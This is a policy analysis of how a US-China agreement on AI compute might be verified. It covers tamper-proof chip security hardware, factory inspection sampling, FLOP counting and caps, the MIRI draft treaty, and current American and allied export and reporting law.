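The most developed proposal for chips that rivals could trust is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned from Petrie and colleagues. In their design, a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and a small extra processor, called the guarantee processor. All data to and from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can check claims about the chip's work and sign them. It can also enforce rules if its firmware contains any. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism wipes the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

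Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but no company sells one, and they expect early versions to compromise on security. They also suggest that the guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless it received a firmware update at set intervals, such as every three months. That would keep security fixes current, but whoever could withhold the update could stop the chips. Chinese regulators objected to the mere possibility of remote shutdown in the H20, and American officials would be unlikely to accept it for chips in Virginia unless they were sure that Beijing could not block the updates.

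Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to reach a design that both sides trust. The quickest is to vet an existing one. But commercial security hardware is often tightly integrated with the rest of the maker's chip and, as CNAS warned, is rarely built to resist a well-resourced attacker. Open-source projects avoid part of this difficulty. One is Caliptra, a root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started together. Even in a published design, though, experts can miss a weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions, which a Chinese reviewer would know well, that America's National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

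A joint design would take longer. Engineers from both countries would start from scratch and justify each choice to one another, so anyone trying to add a backdoor would have to explain an odd decision to suspicious colleagues. Aarne and Petrie think joint design matters most for the enclosure. Mathematicians can prove some properties of software and logic circuits, but physical protection is less well understood and harder to check afterwards.

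If the two governments could not work together even on that, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor. Every output would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their results differed. A backdoor in one would achieve little without a matching backdoor in the other. The mechanism that compares the outputs would still need protection that both sides trusted, perhaps from nested enclosures with each bloc making one layer. To illustrate the extra cost, Aarne and Petrie use a rise in security overhead from 5 to 10 per cent.

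Redundancy could let each side disable the other's chips, and this drawback could matter more than the cost. If any disagreement locks the device, a Chinese-made processor could stop an American accelerator by giving a wrong answer, and an American-made processor could do the same to an accelerator in Guizhou. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in a variant where each bloc builds the security parts for the other's chips. They think this could work for the enclosure but not for the guarantee processor, since a deliberate flaw in the processor might let one bloc restrict the other's computing.

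For attestation alone, a disagreement could trigger an alarm without stopping the chip, which removes most of that danger. A deal that covered only identity and location could also do without a full guarantee processor. The best combination therefore seems to be vetting Caliptra or something similar and designing the enclosure jointly. Aarne and Petrie also think that different parts may need different approaches. The enclosure would probably determine how long the work takes.

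### Watching the factories

A trusted design helps only if factories build it faithfully. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras and resident staff from each bloc in every plant that makes the security parts. Someone other than the manufacturer would test each guarantee processor, with batches assigned to laboratories at random. Some factory machines might be locked so that they could print any other design only with an international representative's approval. Customers would receive random assortments of devices, so a government that had corrupted one batch could not arrange to buy it. Aarne and Petrie would publish all these procedures, since the participating governments are the likely cheats and would know the procedures anyway.

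Inspectors would also take a small random sample of finished devices, such as 1 in 1,000, and test them thoroughly. Some of these they would examine physically in fine detail. Suppose a government slips *n* altered devices into production and inspectors test each device with probability *p*. One altered device escapes testing with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that inspectors test at least one is therefore:

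1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the chance that inspectors sample at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Aarne and Petrie give the same figure, although their footnote mislabels the formula as the chance of sampling none. The result varies greatly with batch size.

| Altered devices | Chance of testing at least one, sampling 1 in 1,000 | Chance of testing at least one, sampling 1 in 100 |
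|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that the tests detect every altered device they are used on. If they detect only half, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 at the lower sampling rate falls from 63 to 39 per cent.

Sampling therefore protects well against a secret attempt to train a leading model, which would need tens of thousands of altered chips. It is weak against model theft because, as Aarne and Petrie note, a single compromised device may be enough to get a powerful model out of the protected system. Inspectors who test 1 device in 1,000 will almost certainly miss it. Large batches of altered chips matter more for a deal about counting and locating chips.

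### Where the checks would fail first

Attestation would probably fail first when each government drew up its initial list of chips, because a chip left off the list would never receive a challenge. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping declared chips within the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They argue that finding hidden chips is the first of these to become impractical as the computing needed to break an agreement falls.

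Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. But it had located the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total, though it was looking only for large sites. Satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

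Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with a census based on chipmakers' records. That should work fairly well for chips that Nvidia sold legally to American cloud companies. In China, a full census would have to include smuggled Nvidia chips, and their owners would have to admit to holding them in breach of American law. Without some kind of amnesty, many of those chips would go unreported.

Among declared chips, the weakest step is keeping the private key secret. Under a matching deal, the host government can practise extracting keys from as many of its own chips as it likes, with the best laboratories in the country and no deadline. Tee and Happel write in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access can potentially extract the keys that location checks rely on. They propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and their method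 re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. They have not yet shown that it would work on a hundred thousand chips, or against a government trying to forge the fingerprints.

If each chip has its own key, a stolen key can be used to impersonate only that chip, so a government that wanted to hide 5,000 chips would have to extract 5,000 keys. Random visits would further raise the risk of being caught, because an inspector could ask to see the chip behind a particular key and examine its enclosure. The signatures are the strongest part of the system, so a cheating government would have little reason to attack them.

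### What the United States would have to open

Chinese inspectors would need the design of an American chip's root of trust, details of how it connects to the rest of the chip, and the source code of the firmware that it measures. The arithmetic circuits that make an Nvidia GPU fast could stay secret. Nvidia and AMD sell their chips widely, so Chinese experts could buy samples and check them against the documents. Google, Amazon and Microsoft keep most of theirs, so they would have to supply samples.

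Chinese inspectors would also need to watch the production of American chips, most of which happens at TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory, and the government in Taipei would be very reluctant to have Chinese officials stationed in its most important industry. Inspectors from a third country might be acceptable, or American companies could add the keys later, at a plant in Arizona or elsewhere. If the keys were added later, inspectors could check the earlier stages only by sampling. To check Chinese chips, American inspectors would have to enter SMIC's plants in Shanghai, where they could learn how many of its chips are defective.

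Opening the data centres would be the largest concession. American operators would have to declare their accelerators, allow landmarks close enough to time the chips' replies, and admit Chinese inspectors at short notice to look for missing chips and damaged enclosures. Washington would want to exempt military and intelligence sites. Beijing would then ask for the same exemption, and either government could move chips into an exempt building and stop answering challenges for them.

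## Usage reporting and caps: how computation would be counted and limited

Attestation could show two governments which chips are in a building, but not how much those chips compute or for what purpose. A deal that limits AI development therefore needs a way to count computation. Most proposals measure it in total FLOP, because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and because an inspector can estimate a run's total without seeing the model.

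### Counting one training run

The calculation multiplies four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the fastest a chip could work on paper. Utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The H200 has the same peak speed as the older H100, about 990 trillion FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 H200s for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation:

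20,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Inspectors can check the number of chips and the dates fairly well, but they must rely on the company's software for utilisation. If the company claimed 30 per cent, its total would fall to 4.6 × 10²⁵, just below a hypothetical cap of 5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors who distrusted the claim could assume 100 per cent, which gives 1.5 × 10²⁶. The chips could not have done more than that in 16-bit arithmetic, but an honest company would have two and a half times its actual computation counted against the cap.

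Numerical precision also matters. An H200 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and the 8-bit numbers, though less precise, are often good enough for training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting either the operations actually done or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Under that rule, a developer could not halve its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

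A company could also split the run, for example by declaring two 45-day runs of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, both below the imaginary cap. If the second run starts from the model the first produced, the result is the same as one long run, so a cap has to cover all the computation that went into a model. Four data centres with 5,000 chips each could also declare separate runs of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP while training a single model over long-distance links. Companies now do their largest runs in a few big data centres because that is convenient, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a government evading a ban would spread the work over many small ones. Inspectors might then have to monitor even sites with a few thousand chips.

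### Who reports, and what Beijing would learn

Usage figures could come from the company that runs the chips, a cloud company's records of what its customers used, or meters in the chips.

| Level of reporting | What Beijing would learn about American firms | How a cheat could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's declaration | The size and dates of each declared run | Leave out a run, split it or understate utilisation |
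| Cloud records | Which developers rent how many chips, from whom and for how long | Spread one job over several accounts or clouds, or alter the records |
| On-chip metering | How much each chip computed, and so how efficiently a company uses its hardware | Extract the chip's key, alter its firmware or move the work to chips without meters |

Developers can easily declare how much computation they used, and the 2023 American executive order on AI relied on such declarations. Cloud records are better evidence when the cloud company and the developer are separate businesses, as is common in America, because each can contradict the other. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, xAI, before SpaceX bought it, was the only large company devoted solely to AI that owned most of the computing power it used. But Epoch AI also finds that Google owns more AI computing power than anyone else, mostly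 in its own TPUs. Since Google also runs the cloud and trains the Gemini models, its cloud records would be little more than another declaration. The same is true of Huawei when it uses its own Ascend chips. And if the Chinese government wanted to hide a run, it could tell a Chinese cloud company to falsify its records.

On-chip meters count the operations a chip performs, so operators could no longer misstate their usage by reporting a false utilisation figure. The meters could also reveal less than cloud records, because a chip might sign only a monthly total, or a statement that it had stayed below a limit, without naming the customer. But a total alone doesn't show whether the chip was training a model or answering customers' questions.

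Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting" to deal with this. A data centre keeps a register of the work its chips have done, and inspectors rerun a sample of the entries to check them. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. In the earlier example, 20,000 chips over 90 days provide 43.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors could account for 42 million of them, the remaining 1.2 million would allow about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. That is enough to hide a violation of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap, though it would hardly matter under a cap of 10²⁷.

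Repeating the work also requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the company's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart admit would be hard to build. They think electricity use alone would probably not reveal what the chips were doing if a government tried to disguise it.

Under any counting method, the reports would mostly describe a few American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) already describes public estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. Usage reports would let Beijing replace these estimates with checked figures, perhaps months before a new model came out.

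### What a cap could limit

A cap on a country's whole stock of chips needs the least information, since inspectors only have to count them. But Epoch AI thinks that most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers, so a stock cap would also restrict banks, universities and ordinary cloud customers. It also would not stop a country from using its whole allowance for one enormous training run.

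A cap on the speed of any one cluster limits how quickly anyone can train a large model, which gives inspectors more time to notice the training. A cap on single training runs most directly targets what most proposals are meant to prevent, but it requires usage reports that both governments believe.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with numerical limits. The strictest, by Scher and colleagues, would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the limit at 10²⁵. Miotti and colleagues and, separately, the physicist Anthony Aguirre would require a licence above 10²⁵ and ban runs above 10²⁷. The example run of 6.2 × 10²⁵ would be banned under the first two proposals and need a licence under the other two.

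Miotti and Aguirre also propose speed caps. Miotti's cap is 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size would need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the speed cap would be the main limit. Aguirre's cap is ten times as high, and a cluster at that limit could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about nine and a half months at the same utilisation.

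### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and published their draft agreement in November 2025. They believe that AI much more capable than humans would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with current methods. Their agreement is meant to stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades. This aim is far more ambitious than putting the same features on American and Chinese chips, but the draft shows what equal obligations might look like in a treaty.

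Developers could freely carry out training runs below 10²² FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission and monitoring, and the agreement would ban runs above 10²⁴. The cap on post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, would be lower, at 10²³. These limits are very tight. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the cluster of 20,000 H200s would pass 10²⁴ in about 35 hours.

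Any group of connected chips faster than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building. At 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. So someone with 16 undeclared chips could do a small run without permission but would need years to do a banned one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so almost no hobbyists would exceed the limit. Almost any serious business would, since a single GB200 NVL72 system from Nvidia or CloudMatrix 384 from Huawei is enough to exceed it.

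Both governments would accept the same main duties:

- **Registers.** Within 120 days, each would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of its chips in declared buildings. It would update the list at least every 90 days.
- **Movements.** Each would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and an international technical body would have to approve the move.
- **Production.** Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared building. A factory that they could not monitor would have to stop making them.
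- **Training runs.** Developers would submit their code, data and a FLOP estimate for any run above 10²². American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the site, would have to approve it in writing.

A Chinese inspector could therefore veto a medium-sized training run in Virginia, and an American inspector could do the same in Guizhou. The inspectors could not take data away, and sensitive sites such as military data centres could have more automated checks and fewer visitors. The draft also allows for equipment that would let a council, initially made up of only the United States and China, disable chips remotely if inspectors could not verify how the chips were being used.

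Scher and colleagues think that governance features secure enough to resist a rival government are still two to five years away, so the agreement would at first rely on on-site inspectors. They also cite a precedent for inspecting TSMC's factories, where Chinese officials would be unwelcome. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

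By the draft's own account, the agreement would give up America's lead in AI, and neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it. The agreement's registers and notices of movement could be used in a much milder deal. The joint veto on training runs probably wouldn't suit such a deal, because it makes sense only if both governments think an ordinary commercial run could endanger the world.

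### The same rule, different burdens

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 75 units of computing power and China has 15. If a treaty capped each country at 20 units, American companies would have to switch off 55, while Chinese companies could add 5. If both countries instead froze their stocks, neither would have to switch anything off, but the American advantage of 5 to 1 would become permanent. The United States would object to the cap and China to the freeze, and each could point out that the rule it disliked treated the two countries unequally.

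A cap on single runs would let China train models as large as any the United States could train, while the United States kept its extra chips. The United States could still do five of the largest permitted runs while China did one. This arrangement seems easier to negotiate than a stock cap, but it is much harder to check.

The real shares are less even than 75 and 15. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10 per cent was in China, including chips made there, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Epoch AI's May 2025 count of GPU clusters gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 per cent. The two figures do not show that China's share fell, because the older count covers known clusters and the newer one relies mainly on customs records.

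China's figure is uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as minimums because they include only verified systems. Smuggled chips are especially hard to count. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, because customers can rent it from abroad. Chinese companies have been renting clusters abroad, so a cap on chips inside China would miss part of their computing.

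The unit used for a cap can also favour one country. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s and provides 170 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. With 170 megawatts, an operator could run roughly 170,000 H100s. Inspectors can check a power line more easily than a chip, but a cap in megawatts would allow an American operator about twice as much computing as Huawei.

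Negotiators could take a long time to agree on a definition of "H100-equivalent", because the term already has more than one meaning. Under the MIRI draft, a chip that matches the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but has no faster 8-bit mode counts as one H100. The same chip would count as about half an H100 under Epoch AI's method, which compares chips by their 8-bit speed where they have one.

A uniform cap can affect data centres very unevenly. Under Aguirre's speed cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, Horinger would be just below the limit, at about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second at 16-bit speed. Horinger has only 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 would be more than ten times over the limit if it worked as a single cluster.

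A freeze now might suit Beijing better than the illustration suggests because, on Epoch AI's forecasts, China would otherwise fall further behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. It calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable high-speed memory in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

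Other forecasters are more optimistic about China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of computing power at around 11 per cent, measured in gigawatts, and assumes it will rise to 15 per cent by 2031. If Chinese leaders expect that rise, they have a reason to wait. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as the main source of AI computing power in China, which may also encourage them to wait.

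### Old chips, cheaper training and inference

Any cap that relies on on-chip meters starts with millions of chips that have none, but continued growth would soon make them a small share of total computing power. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, reaching the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, if every new chip had a meter and no old chips were retired, today's chips would provide 30 per cent of the total after one year and 9 per cent after two.

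Scher and colleagues are not reassured by this, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. That 9 per cent would still include every chip in use today. Freezing the stock would prolong the problem, since metered chips could be added only as old ones wore out. Governments could add hardware to existing chips, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one such device in less than two years. Inspectors could instead monitor old chips from outside, through their power supply and network cables, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether that would work in every case.

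More efficient training methods weaken a cap even if everyone obeys it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven by itself. Better training data also help. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Similar scores on a few benchmarks don't establish similar general ability, but the example fits the trend.

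The two governments could respond by lowering the cap each year. To allow for a threefold annual gain in training efficiency, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall below 4 × 10²² within three years. Inspectors would then have to find much smaller secret sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days but would need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷. A high cap is therefore much easier to enforce, but it also permits much more capable models. The MIRI draft would ban research into more efficient training to try to avoid this trade-off, but enforcing that ban would require far more than a chip can check.

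Run caps also don't cover inference, which is running a model after training. A country with five times as many chips could run five times as many copies of the same model, or let each copy work longer on a hard problem, which often improves the answer. Scher and colleagues accepted this gap partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. Models have improved considerably since then, so that reason is weaker.

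If a deal leaves inference unrestricted, inspectors have to tell it apart from training. Chips in a training run constantly exchange large updates to the model, while chips running inference mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could serve customers, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

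This separation is less clear for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Making the attempts is inference, and the results are often just text, so a group of chips with slow outside connections could produce millions of attempts and send them to a training cluster elsewhere. Inspectors would have to decide whether to count that work toward the cap, and they could not determine this from a meter that only counts operations.

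## What American and allied law requires of chips today

Federal law puts many duties on AI chips that are exported but almost none on those that stay in the United States. A company shipping chips to Malaysia needs a licence or an exemption and has to find out who will use them. A company in Virginia can generally install the same chips without telling the federal government how many it has or what they compute. Matching obligations would therefore require a new domestic duty, because Beijing would want to check chips inside the United States.

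| Measure | Position on 4 December 2026 | Does it cover chips inside the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department rule on data centres | In force since 19 November | No |
| Chip Security Act | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law | No |
| AI Overwatch Act | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law | No |
| Executive order on AI (2023) | Revoked in January 2025 | Yes, for very large clusters and training runs |
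| AI diffusion rule (2025) | Never enforced, now rescinded | No |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | It concerns company controls, not chips |
| EU AI Act | In force | Only through reports on models offered in Europe |

### The Commerce Department's rule on data centres

Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Under a January 2026 rule on the H200, officials were to review sales to China case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that the sales would not materially delay American orders, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains. By 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000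 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

The November rule extends these controls from chip sales to the rental of chips' computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's department therefore helped tighten chip controls while he was leading the AI dialogue with China.

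An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 in 16-bit arithmetic scores about 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the limit is roughly 758 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips would take 39 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount at which the MIRI draft would ban a training run.

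Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among several sites, because the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres. It also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Johor starts renting its chips to a Chinese developer, the operator must apply for a licence, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

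This requirement resembles usage reporting, but it relies on customer records that no meter in the chip checks. It also treats companies in the same country differently. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. For US-headquartered recipients, monthly reports are enough, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would also have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

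The department's power comes from a statute on exports, so the rule does not cover a chip that has never left the United States. A Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia without triggering the rule. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, could close that gap by letting the department license remote access.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would add a check on where exported chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the act would cost the government $12 million up to 2031.

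Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) set out a detailed version in June, when he tried to attach the bill to the House's defence bill. It covers accelerators designed or marketed for data centres, including foreign products similar to those on the American control list, but not ordinary processors or network switches. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that is exported, or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow a reliable check on whether the chip has gone illegally to a country such as China.

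Companies could meet this requirement in several ways:

- **Inspection.** Someone regularly audits or counts the chips at the customer's approved site.
- **A company's statement.** An American-based company, or another that the department trusts, confirms that all the chips are accounted for. The bill calls this an attestation, but the chip itself signs nothing.
- **Timed signals.** A trusted landmark server checks the chip's location from its replies.
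- **Other methods.** The department can accept anything else that gives significant confidence.

An American cloud company that kept secure control of its chips abroad might therefore comply without any new function in the chip. Huizenga's version is looser than the August 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025), which required location verification for every covered chip and required licence holders to notify the government of problems. Under Huizenga's version, the final rule "may include" a duty to report chips whose location nobody can confirm, but it doesn't have to. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* still described notification as a requirement in December, so the final text may be stricter.

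The clause on kill switches is narrower than some of the bill's supporters suggest. The bill doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that stops a chip working outside a set area) or hardware changes for location checks, but it doesn't forbid them either, and it preserves the department's other powers. After a further study, the department could also require "enhanced" mechanisms.

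Under another clause, nothing in the bill directs the department to apply its requirements to chips in the United States. A third clause, which bears directly on Chinese chips, would let the department waive the requirements if they overburdened American competitiveness, they conflicted with national security, and existing export powers had not dealt with a large supply of foreign chips that lacked the features. If Huawei sold many unmonitored Ascend chips abroad, the bill's remedy would be to free Nvidia from the checks rather than to seek the same checks on Huawei.

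The route to a final vote was the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. By November the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, as The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The House's version had no comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). Support grew after allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia, had helped supply restricted chips to China.

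On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put all three bills in the final package. Eastland reported this for Bloomberg the next day, citing people familiar with the talks, who said the bills had changed little. Congress still had to publish and pass the package, and Trump had to sign it.

### The AI Overwatch Act and Foster's licence

The AI Overwatch Act would restrict which chips the president can allow to be sold to China. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200. Lau and colleagues say the updated version makes the ban permanent. The two accounts may differ because they describe competing drafts. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that exports would not reduce American supply or help unauthorised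 users gain remote access, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

The ban would put no governance feature on any chip, but it would limit what Washington could offer China for putting such features on Chinese chips alone. If it became law in December 2026, Trump could not offer Blackwells in return for location checks on Ascends until mid-2028 at the earliest, unless Congress changed the law. He could still offer attestation on American chips, although he might need Congress for that too.

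Representative Bill Foster wants to go further than tracking. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, he told MIT Technology Review that next year he will propose an operating licence for advanced processors, which each chip would have to verify before connecting. In 2025, he told Reuters that he wanted regulators to stop chips from starting up without a valid export licence.

Foster has not published a text, so it is unclear whether the plan would cover chips inside the United States. If it did, it would be the first serious American proposal for a hardware control on domestic chips. It would also resemble the remote shutdown that Chinese regulators complained about in the H20 case, because the issuer could refuse to renew a chip's licence. Beijing might accept such a system for its own chips if it issued the licences, but that arrangement would be unlikely to reassure Washington.

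### Duties inside the United States

The United States once required reports on domestic computing. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, so the run of 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP described earlier would have been too small to report. The threshold was lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and total computing power. That speed is roughly what 100,000 H100s reach in 16-bit arithmetic, and it is also the cap Aguirre proposes for a cluster.

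Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that allows the president to collect information about industries important to defence. Some critics thought he had stretched the law too far, but no court settled the question. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had made a final rule.

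Washington treats chips at home and abroad very differently. A foreign data centre may now need a licence to rent the equivalent of about 750 H100s to Chinese customers. Under Biden's order, an American company could build a cluster more than 100 times larger before it had to tell the government.

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have capped chip imports country by country. The United States and 18 close allies were exempt, and most other countries faced caps that they could negotiate upwards, as Fortune (2025) reported. Each capped country had a basic allowance of about 50,000 H100s up to 2027. American hyperscalers could obtain a general authorisation to build abroad if they kept at least half of their advanced computing power in the United States. The rule therefore restricted American companies in a way that protected the American lead. The November 2026 rule rescinded it,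 along with its controls on model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model.

Since then the main federal effort on advanced AI has been voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord in which the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. No court can enforce the accord, and Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it. It commits Nvidia to better oversight of itself but does not require attestation on its chips.

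Congress is willing to impose duties on American data centres for other reasons. A law that Trump signed on 3 December requires new ones to plan how they will pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply (Neenan 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). Voters notice their electricity bills, but no comparable group is demanding that Google report its TPUs. California goes further on safety, with a 2025 law that requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, though it sets no requirements for chips.

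### What allied law adds

The European Union already applies the same computing threshold to American and Chinese developers. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, report serious incidents and document how much computation it used. These duties apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its training chips are located.

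This duty is the closest current law comes to matching usage reports, but it relies largely on what developers report. The Commission receives no signed figures from the chips, and a developer can avoid the duty by keeping a model out of Europe. The threshold also affects countries unequally. DeepSeek-V3 falls below it, while the largest American models are well above it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a computing threshold, which a decree sets at 10²⁶ FLOP. Japan's 2025 AI law relies mainly on voluntary cooperation and has no such threshold. Neither country is known to require attestation or location checks on accelerators, so a matching deal that covered chips used in either country would probably need new national laws. For chips sold in the Netherlands, the requirement would more naturally come from the EU, which sets many product rules for all its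 members.

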